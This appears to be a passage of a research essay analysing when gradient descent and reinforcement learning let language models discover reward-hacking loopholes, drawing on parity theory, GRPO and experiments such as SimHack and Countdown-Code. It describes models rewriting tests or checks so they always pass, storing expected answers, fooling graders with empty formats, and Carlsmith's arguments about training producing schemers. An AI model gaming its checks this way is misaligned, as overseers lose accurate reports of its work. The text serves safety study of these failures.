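It is tempting to reason that training stays in its basin and so stays near good behaviour. The premise has some support, including from Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, who asked why networks don't wander along the low-loss routes that connect them. Their answer involves the noise in SGD. Imagine a valley with a level floor and walls that get steeper further along. Random steps keep carrying the network up the walls, and on average it slides back towards the part where the valley is wider. In their toy model the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its centre, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. The loss on the floor is zero everywhere, but noise of strength T still produces an average push along the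 valley, proportional to

−T × g′(y) / g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen. The push disappears without noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on real networks by placing a small image classifier at several points on a low-loss route and training it with SGD, returning it to the route after every 15 steps. The classifier drifted back to the nearer end, even where that meant a slightly higher loss, and it drifted faster when the training was noisier. They conclude that crossing such a route by chance is extremely unlikely. But without the forced returns, the classifier left the route in other directions, so the experiment doesn't show where an unconstrained network would end up.

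Even if training stays in its basin, the basin may contain a loophole. When the hump in the one-weight example is flattened, the intended solution and the loophole share one basin, with the loophole at the bottom. The BERT results are a milder real case, since even the better group averaged well below the 50% expected from guessing on the word-overlap questions.

Low-loss paths may also lead out of the basin. Building on earlier theorems, Lubana and colleagues show that in a network with enough spare capacity, some low-loss path joins any two solutions that fit the data, however different their rules. But researchers trace such paths using both endpoints, and gradient descent runs without that information. On a flat path it has no slope to follow, and noise may push it back. If the path descends steadily towards a better-scoring loophole, the gradient pulls the network along it unless the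 noise is strong enough to prevent it.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "basin" having two meanings. Juneja and colleagues use it for a region in which straight lines between networks cross no significant barrier. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* uses it for any low-loss region joined by a path, however winding. In that looser sense, Lubana's two kinds of network share a basin although one relies on the photograph and the other on the box, so staying in the basin would guarantee almost nothing about behaviour.

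## Loopholes that pay only when complete

Some exploits have parts that earn no reward separately. For instance, a coding model that changes a test's expected answer may gain nothing unless it also disables the check that detects altered tests. Gradient descent follows small improvements in the score, and the first half of such an exploit produces none. Theorists have studied this difficulty using a puzzle called parity, in which a partial solution scores no better than no solution.

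### Parity as an all-or-nothing problem

The input is a string of d random bits. Only some of them matter, and the network has to learn which from examples. The correct answer is "odd" or "even", depending on how many of the relevant bits are ones.

Suppose the relevant bits are the second, fifth and ninth. A network that uses the second and fifth but ignores the ninth is right exactly half the time, because the ninth bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. Including an irrelevant bit has the same effect. Every wrong set of bits, even a nearly right one, therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

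*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) notes that a network with one hidden layer of only k + 1 neurons can compute the parity of k bits. Ordinary algebra can recover the relevant bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If a network fails to learn parity, then, the cause is the training method rather than the lack of a small solution or of data.

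### Why the gradient carries so little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah analysed this failure in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They consider a collection H of possible targets, no two of which are correlated. For functions with two possible answers, each equally common, this means that any two agree on exactly half of the inputs, as different parities do. Their theorem limits how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights w can vary with the choice of target h:

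variance of ∇L_h(w) over all h in H ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here |H| is the number of targets, and G(w)² is an upper bound on the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. Doubling the number of uncorrelated targets halves the limit.

The reason is easiest to see for the squared loss ½(p − h)², where p is the network's output. Write g for the derivative of p with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss is then

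average of (p × g) − average of (h × g)

Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between h and g. A single function can't correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations add up to at most G², so their average over the targets is at most G²/|H|.

Thirty bits allow 2³⁰ different parities, or about 1.07 billion. The part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/33,000, the square root of the limit. Estimating the gradient from B examples adds a random error of roughly G/√B, so a batch would need about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible inputs, before the signal was as large as the noise.

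The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. Learning became harder as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The theorem holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not solve the problem.

The spare dimensions that let large networks avoid barriers are no help here, because barriers need not be the cause. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that combines its inputs in a branching structure. They proved that from any imperfect setting of the weights, some path leads to a lower loss without rising on the way, provided the network is able to represent the target. This is true even for parity. But at one half-learned setting,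 moving the weights a small distance δ lowers the loss by at most

C × δ^(n/2 + 1)

where n is the number of bits and C is a constant. With 32 bits and a move of 0.1, the limit is C × 10⁻¹⁷. A path with no barrier on it is of little use to gradient descent if it is almost perfectly flat.

### Starting weights that make parity learnable

The variance theorem is about a target chosen at random from a large collection, but a loophole is one particular behaviour, and a network's starting weights might happen to suit it.

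Shoshani and Shamir largely closed this gap for ordinary random starting weights. They proved that a standard network with one hidden layer fails to learn any fixed parity of enough bits unless the number of training steps, or some other quantity such as the network's width, grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. Their proof assumes that the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve and that each training step includes a little random noise.

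Whether a network learns a parity can depend on its starting weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied the case in which every bit is relevant. A network whose starting weights are all +1 or −1 learns this parity in a manageable number of steps, but the same network does no better than guessing if its starting weights are drawn from a bell curve. This parity depends only on how many bits are ones, and a neuron with weights of ±1 already computes a closely related count.

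Abbe and Sandon (2020) give a more general exception in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They showed how to construct starting weights from which SGD, using one example at a time, makes the network carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including the algebraic method for parity. The construction doesn't require knowing the relevant bits in advance. It stops working for parity if each step uses the gradient over all the data, with a little noise added. Nobody trains real models from such weights, but the result shows that SGD can learn some all-or-nothing solutions.

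A pretrained language model's weights aren't random and already contain many skills that an exploit might use, so hardness results for random starting weights don't directly apply to it. Real tasks are also usually easier to learn than parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the example of a photograph, where the objects are correlated with whether the scene is outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network can easily learn something about a single pixel's colour and improve from there.

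In the same paper, a network trained on 1,000 pictures of black and white squares, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd, learned to label all the training pictures correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. When training can't reach the all-or-nothing solution, it may still achieve an excellent score by other means, in this case memorisation.

### Progress before the loss falls

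Parity becomes much easier when only a few bits are relevant. There are 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, compared with a billion ways to choose any number of them. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen network designs on parities of two, three or four bits out of as many as 30. All the designs could learn these parities within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. In most of them the error stayed close to 50% for a long time, then quickly dropped to zero.

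SGD does not seem to find the answer by wandering at random. If it did, a few lucky runs should succeed almost at once, but none did in a million runs on small problems. Runs that began with the same weights but used different examples also took similar amounts of time, which would not happen if success were down to chance.

Barak and colleagues attribute the success to a small bias in the gradient. In a five-bit example, each bit is +1 or −1, two bits are relevant, and a single neuron starts with all its weights at 1. This neuron can't compute the parity by itself. But if the loss rewards agreement between its output and the correct answer, the gradient is about 0.19 in size for each relevant bit's weight and 0.06 for each of the others. This difference shrinks rapidly as the problem grows, but it can build up over many steps until the relevant bits dominate.

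The researchers detected this build-up by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew while the loss was still flat. With limited data they also observed grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence to a developer watching for loopholes that nothing is happening. But the number of steps needed rises steeply with the number of relevant bits, so success with three or four bits doesn't imply success with fifteen.

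### Staircases and leaps

Training can learn much larger combinations when smaller parts of them also improve the score. With bits of +1 and −1, a parity is simply a product, so the parity of three bits is x₁x₂x₃. Compare two targets:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁x₂x₃

The first target is a staircase. The bit x₁ is useful by itself, so the network learns to use it quickly. It then needs only one more bit to learn x₁x₂, and another to learn x₁x₂x₃. The second target has no such intermediate steps, so the network has to find all three bits together.

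Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity called leap complexity. For a given ordering of the target's terms, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces. The target's leap complexity is the smallest leap that any ordering achieves. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and the product alone has a leap of 3. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4.

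They predict that the number of SGD steps grows roughly as

d^max(leap − 1, 1)

where d is the total number of bits. With 100 bits, this gives about 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the product of three, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A product of eight bits would take about 10¹⁴ steps, but adding a term for the first four bits to the target reduces this to about a million.

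In one experiment, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The network learned them in order, with a plateau before each new term. The 14-bit product alone would take 10²⁶ steps by the formula, while the full target, with a leap of 5, would take 10⁸. The formula is a conjecture for networks in general. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it only for two-layer networks learning certain functions, with some restrictions on how SGD runs.

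The prediction assumes that each step uses one new example. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a variant of SGD that learns the parity of k bits in a number of steps proportional to log d, but each step uses roughly d^(k−1) examples. Large batches can thus reduce the number of steps, but training still requires a large number of examples.

Developers can also help gradient descent find an all-or-nothing solution by teaching the intermediate steps directly. In another experiment from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, a network looked at several pictures of sloping lines and had to say whether the number sloping in a given direction was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone stopped making progress as the number of pictures grew, even with 20,000 training steps. Training that also supplied the direction of each line worked much better with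 2,500 steps.

Language models can write out such steps as text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes how models can learn parity efficiently from worked solutions, whereas researchers believe that learning it from answers alone takes exponentially many examples. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a similar idea to the parity of 16 bits out of 30. Its training has four stages, one for each level of a calculation that combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

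Worked solutions may not be necessary. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) compares several ways of teaching a model the parity of ten unknown bits. A model that faced the full problem from the start, with no room for intermediate work, stayed at 50% accuracy. Gradually increasing both the difficulty and the room for intermediate work let models learn parities that they did not learn when only the difficulty increased.

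### A three-step exploit

Suppose a coding model can cheat in three steps, each of which works only after the ones before it and makes another third of the tests pass. One grader pays for the share of tests that pass, and a second pays only if they all pass. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the model takes each step when it has the chance. If it otherwise passes no tests, its average scores are

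- (p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃) / 3 with the first grader
- p₁p₂p₃ with the second

If all three probabilities start at 1%, the gradients are as follows.

| Probability | Paid for each third | Paid only for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.337 | 0.0001 |
| p₂ | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| p₃ | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

The gradient for the first step is thousands of times larger with the first grader than with the second. Once p₁ reaches 99%, the gradient for p₂ rises to about 0.33, and the third step follows in the same way. With the second grader, every gradient starts tiny. These gradients are also hard to estimate from a limited number of attempts, because most batches would contain no complete exploit.

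Partial credit therefore makes this loophole easier to reach. Removing it has a cost, however, because honest solutions often depend on partial credit too.

An exploit that is rewarded only when complete is still easier to learn than parity. If the model took each of three steps independently half the time, it would complete the exploit in one attempt out of eight, but in one out of four when it took the first step, so training would already favor that step. The rule "all three steps" can be written as the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8, where x is +1 for a step taken and −1 for a step missed. Expanding the product gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ as separate terms, so the rule's leap is only 1. Such an exploit is hard to learn mainly when the model rarely takes the other steps. If the model already takes all but one of the steps for ordinary reasons, it may need just one more change.

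Sometimes half an exploit is worse than none. Imagine that honest work scores 0.5, altering a test and disabling the check scores 1, and doing only one of these scores 0. If the model alters the test with probability p and disables the check with probability q, independently of each other, its average score is

0.5(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

Raising p improves this score only if q is above one third. A model that rarely does either will learn to do each even less often. This is a barrier like the hump in the one-weight network.

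### Whether small changes can lead to scheming

The same question arises for a much more worrying kind of behaviour. A model is scheming if it understands that it is in training and performs well in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, examines what he calls the "nearest max-reward goal" argument:

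1. When a model first understands its training, it probably has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
2. By then it knows enough to work out what training rewards and to do that strategically.
3. The easiest way for SGD to raise its reward to the maximum is to give it a goal that makes scheming worthwhile.
4. So SGD turns it into a schemer.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In its favour, a great many ambitious long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so one of them may well be close to whatever goal the model has. Against it, earlier training has pushed the model towards goals that earn reward honestly. For example, a model that collects round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. A model driven by many entangled habits may also be harder to redirect towards a long-term plan than one with a single, separate goal.

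Carlsmith's objection about small changes would defeat the argument whichever goal is nearest. His example comes from Hubinger's argument that making a goal long-term takes only a small change. A model wants gold coins during the current episode (one training task), and SGD changes it to want them over all time. Described in words, the change only deletes a time limit. But the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes in the weights, and a slightly longer time horizon may bring no extra reward. If the model still has no hope of escaping retraining within that horizon, it has no reason to scheme. Carlsmith compares this to a person who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future.

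Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rely on it. He argues that people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in very high-dimensional spaces, and gives "you can't evolve eyes" as an example of such a mistake. SGD may work as well as it does because those spaces often contain paths that nobody expected.

That is a good reason not to treat the objection as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that a path to scheming exists. The parity results show that extra dimensions don't always give gradient descent a usable slope. Evolution also benefited from useful intermediate stages. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* describes an experiment with self-copying computer programs that mutated and competed. Complex logical abilities often evolved from simpler ones, provided selection favoured the simpler ones too. No particular intermediate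 stage was essential, and the first programs with a complex ability were only one or two mutations away from parents that lacked it.

Carlsmith describes a route to scheming in which each small change would increase reward. A long-term drive, perhaps a form of curiosity, might arise for unrelated reasons as one of many in the model and lead to a little scheming. If that scheming earned some extra reward, SGD could gradually strengthen the drive.

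## In reinforcement learning, a loophole must be sampled before it is rewarded

The three-step exploit was hard to learn mainly because the model rarely took the steps. Even a one-step loophole is hard to learn if the model almost never tries it, because reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces. A behaviour's propensity, meaning how often the model produces it before reward training begins, therefore strongly affects whether training makes it common and how long that takes.

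### How rarity slows learning

Suppose a model uses an exploit with probability p and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which earns D less. As in the raspberry example, where D was 99, a single weight z controls p. This weight is the log-odds of the exploit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and raising it slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

p(1 − p)D

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) covers any number of behaviours, each with its own weight. The gradient for each weight is the behaviour's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average reward. With two behaviours, this simplifies to the same expression.

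A small p slows learning in two ways. A step of size α raises z by only about αDp, which raises p by only about p times that amount, or αDp². So 1/p falls by about αD per step, and the exploit takes over after roughly 1/(αDp) steps. An exploit ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. With αD = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Starting probability | Steps to reach 50% | Share of those steps spent below 1% |
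|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | none |
| 1% | 110 | none |
| 0.1% | 1,016 | 89% |
| 0.01% | 10,021 | 99% |

The exploit is too rare to notice for most of the wait. Halfway through the run that starts at 0.1%, its probability is still only 0.2%.

In this simple setting, Mei and colleagues prove that training always finds the best behaviour eventually if each step uses the exact gradient, but the time it needs depends on how rare that behaviour becomes along the way. In one of their examples, three behaviours earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the model starts with a 5% chance of the best and a 1% chance of the second best, training converges quickly. If those two probabilities are swapped, the second-best behaviour takes over first, and training needs more than 7,000 steps to escape from it. The escape is slow partly because the best behaviour is only 0.1 better than average once nearly every answer earns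 0.9. In the same way, a mediocre loophole that the model already uses can delay a better one for a long time.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to real training, which estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers and may never sample the exploit.

### How GRPO compares answers

Many developers train language models with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model gives several answers to the same problem, a grader scores them, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

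advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers when the grader gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the others.

| Answers accepted | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
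| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

An exploit therefore gets its largest boost on problems where nearly every other answer fails. Under this method, the size of its reward hardly matters because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a very large reward can't make up for an exploit being rarely sampled. For example, an exploit that earns 1,000 among seven answers that earn 1 has an advantage of 2.47, the same as one that earns 1 among seven that earn 0.

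### Which loophole a model exploits first

Lyu and colleagues, who ran the experiment with seeded exploits described earlier, wanted to predict which of a grader's flaws a model would exploit. They studied 14 answer patterns with no mathematical content, such as a lone opening curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Before each run, they used 4,000 of the starting model's answers to estimate each pattern's propensity, the rate at which the model produced it. They also submitted each pattern to the grader on 471 problems to measure how often the grader wrongly accepted it. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates.

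Each training step in their runs used 256 answers. Suppose the model produces the bracket 4% of the time and the grader accepts it 63% of the time, as one of their graders did. Each step then contains an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5, rewarded exploits. If the model instead produces the bracket 0.01% of the time, which is roughly how often the original model produced all 14 patterns combined, a rewarded exploit appears about once every 62 steps, or about five times in a 300-step run.

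This explains why the three runs without seeding showed no exploitation. In the other 33 main runs, the researchers first put each pattern into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in a short round of supervised training. They rotated these shares between starting models so that a pattern's propensity didn't depend on how well it fooled the graders. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the grader had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

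| Measured before training | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was exploited first |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Rate of false acceptance | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training began. In four of these, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. In the other six, they seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six.

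Exposure had less of an advantage over acceptance rate alone in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four main graders, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for acceptance rate. But the seeding had given all the patterns fairly similar propensities. Propensity would probably matter more in an ordinary model, where some exploits are thousands of times rarer than others.

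A grader's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. Of two related graders, one judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and the other 93.3%. The model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

The timing agrees well with the 1/p calculation. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the model exploited it. By then the pattern had usually been rewarded several hundred times, between 234 and 804 in the main runs. At a propensity of 0.01% and an acceptance rate of 63%, 300 rewards would take about 18,600 steps at a steady pace.

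Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, as would be expected when GRPO compares each answer with the average for the same problem. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. A bracket accepted 63% of the time therefore scores well above average on a hard problem but no better than average on an easy one, where training does not reinforce it.

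The first exploit didn't always last. In six runs a second pattern became common later, and in all six the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once one exploit appears in most of each group's answers, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the grader accepts more often still has a positive advantage. In one run the bracket, with an acceptance rate of 69%, began to spread rapidly at step 40, and "Thought process:", at 86%, followed at step 50. In another run the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first exploit remained common. Training can therefore move from one loophole to a higher-scoring one if the model is still producing the second when the first becomes dominant.

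All this evidence comes from short runs of one small model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 33 seeded runs share only three starting models, and the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of their supervised examples. The experiment tests what happens once a model has a given propensity. It can't show how often exploits arise naturally, and a larger model might find loopholes outside the 14 patterns.

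### When exploitation begins

A higher rate of cheating at the start of training doesn't always mean that cheating takes over sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs with two sizes of language model on coding problems. In its main set of problems, the instructions mention that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but don't show the function. The model can write its own, much more lenient version and earn full reward. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer than models that cheated less to reach the first step at which at least half of their answers were cheats.

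Even with the same starting model, the takeover time changed with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. It also varied between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical takeover time in five others with the same settings, the error averaged 24%. They also built a simulator that tracks how often the model solves each problem honestly, cheats or fails. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, and its average error on the larger model was 11%.

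Lyu and colleagues ranked loopholes within a single run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings, so these results don't contradict each other. Exposure would predict some of the differences between runs. More answers per problem led to earlier cheating, presumably because a rare exploit then appears more often. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier cheating. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit.

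Exposure alone does not easily explain another of their findings. In a second set of problems, code earned full reward if it passed the examples printed in the instructions. At first, faulty programs that happened to pass were relatively common, and programs that simply stored the expected answers were much rarer. Yet stored answers came to dominate, even though both earned the same reward and exposure would have favoured the faulty programs. A likely reason is that storing answers works on almost any problem, while a faulty program written for one problem is of little use on the next. Learning to store answers on one problem therefore makes the model more likely to do so on others.

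An exploit can also become more frequent before it has earned much reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which a grader gives a secret bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers trained a model in eight settings, each with one bonus. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and never began in the other two, where the researchers suspect the rewarded feature was too rare.

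Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio for this association is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is less common. The two self-praise settings had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. For the two features with ratios just above 1, it began at steps 116 and 68. A feature that accompanies good work becomes more common as the model improves, so it is no longer rare by the time its own bonus matters. This correlation covers only six settings, but it suggests one way an initially rare exploit could become reachable without anyone planting it.

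The model's existing abilities also affected how quickly exploitation spread. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to include each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with three of them, but only 66% of the time with the format. The format also spread the slowest once exploitation had begun. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

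Lyu and colleagues cite similar evidence from CATCH, a 2026 test environment with deliberate loopholes in coding tasks. When the model exploited the loopholes depended on how prone it was to do so at the start and on how hard it was to earn reward honestly.

### How a few examples can supply the propensity

Developers often train a model on worked solutions from a stronger model before they begin reinforcement learning. If some of those solutions cheat, the model can learn to cheat before it receives any reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tests this with arithmetic puzzles. The model receives one file that contains the puzzle and another that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target number to an easier one or rewriting the check so that it always passes.

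The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the puzzles. They then gave the models that hadn't cheated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, as developers commonly do, but a solution that rewrites the check also passes, and about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) contained cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of the reinforcement learning that followed, but several began to within 100 steps. Two eventually cheated in more than 80% of their answers, although Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated at all.

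In three smaller models, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, cheating generally began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples contained cheating than when 5% did. The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. One model that had learned from o4-mini's solutions almost always rewrote the check, while one that had learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Small differences in the earlier data can therefore determine which of several available loopholes reward training amplifies.

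### Whether reward training can leave the starting model's range

If reinforcement learning only made existing behaviours more common, it could not teach a model to exploit a loophole outside the starting model's range. Researchers have debated a similar question about useful skills. They usually measure a model's range by how many problems it solves at least once in k attempts, called pass@k.

Almost any output is possible in principle, because a language model gives every permitted sequence of words some probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore ask which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. If its chance of success is s, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability

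1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With a one-in-10,000 chance, 1,024 attempts reveal a solution only about 10% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly with a thousand or more attempts per problem. After training, one model with 1.5 billion weights solved 48 problems that it had never solved before, but failed on 175 that it had previously solved. It solved another 2,388 both before and after training. Training mainly made the models more reliable. On a difficult set of graph-colouring puzzles, it raised a related model's first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts that model could solve every puzzle even before training.

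Chance could move some problems in or out of range, but it wouldn't produce more than three times as many losses as gains. A more serious doubt is that the benchmarks may check only the final answer. Over thousands of attempts, a model that guesses widely will sometimes be right by luck, which could make the untrained model's range look larger than it is.

Supervised training on worked solutions can teach a model something it would never have sampled. With the same starting model and problems, supervised training kept or widened the range on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

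*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the narrowing. Most of the useful rewards come from problems the model already solves fairly often. In the paper's experiments, training updates increasingly made correct answers to other problems less likely, so problems the model rarely solved produced even fewer successes to learn from. After about 300 steps, the model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than before training, although its accuracy on a single attempt had improved. A rare exploit could disappear from a model's answers in the same way.

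Whether training strengthens one step of a longer solution depends on what the model does next. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this with the ratio

P(success if the model takes the step) / P(success if it does not)

Training makes the step more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. For example, a model might guess the answer to a certain kind of problem correctly 10% of the time, but reach the correct answer only 2% of the time after writing down the right equation, because it usually makes a mistake in the algebra. The ratio is 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2, so training makes the model less likely to write the equation. If better algebra raised the 2% to 30%, the ratio would be 3 and training would make the model more likely to write it.

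Barzilai and colleagues prove that when correct steps have a clear advantage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long, as with parity, or the model can end up with an inferior method. They assume that the model already has every individual skill and that training only chooses between them, so their theory can't show whether new skills appear.

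The best evidence that reward training can take a model beyond the solutions it samples at the start comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its puzzles use a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen them before. On one group of puzzles, a model with four billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, and training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, before switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its answers were complete solutions, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

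Sun and colleagues call this grokking, although here the training reward itself stayed close to zero until the jump. They think the model discovered a key strategy at the jump. But the plateau may have been a period of steady growth from a very low rate. By the 1/p calculation, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% spends 89% of its rise time below 1%. Each training step used 768 answers, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 complete solutions over those 450 steps.

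On either account, partial credit made the solutions reachable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a behaviour a model initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete behaviour earned reward, but the rate rose to nearly 50% when intermediate progress earned reward too. On a harder group of puzzles, however, the model in the experiment by Sun and colleagues never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they called for a similar method. Pattern-matching puzzles helped with the target group, which also involved finding patterns, while equally difficult number puzzles did not.

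Both sides of the debate may therefore be right about different starting models. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes whether a model can carry out each part of a solution from whether it ever produces the whole solution in a feasible number of attempts. In Qu's experiments, models that could reliably do every part sometimes failed to improve because they never put the parts together. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the parts made large gains possible. Missing parts are a bigger obstacle. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic skills helped little with harder tasks that also required an unfamiliar skill. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly made answers the model already knew easier to retrieve.

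The same distinctions should apply to loopholes. A coding model that can edit files and has learned how tests work can already perform the individual steps of many exploits, and partial credit could train it to combine them, as in the three-step exploit.

Without partial credit or examples, training takes a long time to reach a rare loophole. Suppose a model produces an exploit once in a million answers and the grader always accepts it. If the exploit needs about 300 rewards to become common, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the model must give about 300 million answers at that rate. The 325 runs collected by Deng and colleagues contain about 19 million answers in total. Larger models may need fewer rewards, and the estimate assumes that the exploit's frequency stays at one in a million while training changes everything else the model does.

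## How extreme the loopholes found in practice have been

By these estimates, training should almost never reach an exploit that a model produces once in a million answers. Yet some documented exploits look at least that unlikely. How remote they really were depends on what the model could already do, so it helps to sort them by their distance from its behaviour before reward training. A rough scale has four steps:

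1. Stronger habits: the model already tends to write long or flattering answers, and training makes them longer or more flattering.
2. Format tricks: the model gives an answer of the right shape with nothing in it, such as the lone bracket that fooled graders in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.
3. Test tampering: the model changes the check instead of doing the work.
4. System exploits: the model gets its score through a weakness in the surrounding computer system that no example had shown it.

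The scale measures distance rather than harm, so flattery that encourages someone's delusions could do more damage than a rewritten test in a training exercise, even though the flattery ranks lower. Distance also depends on the starting model. Editing a test file is a smaller step for a model trained to edit code than for one that has only written essays.

### Recent cases at each step

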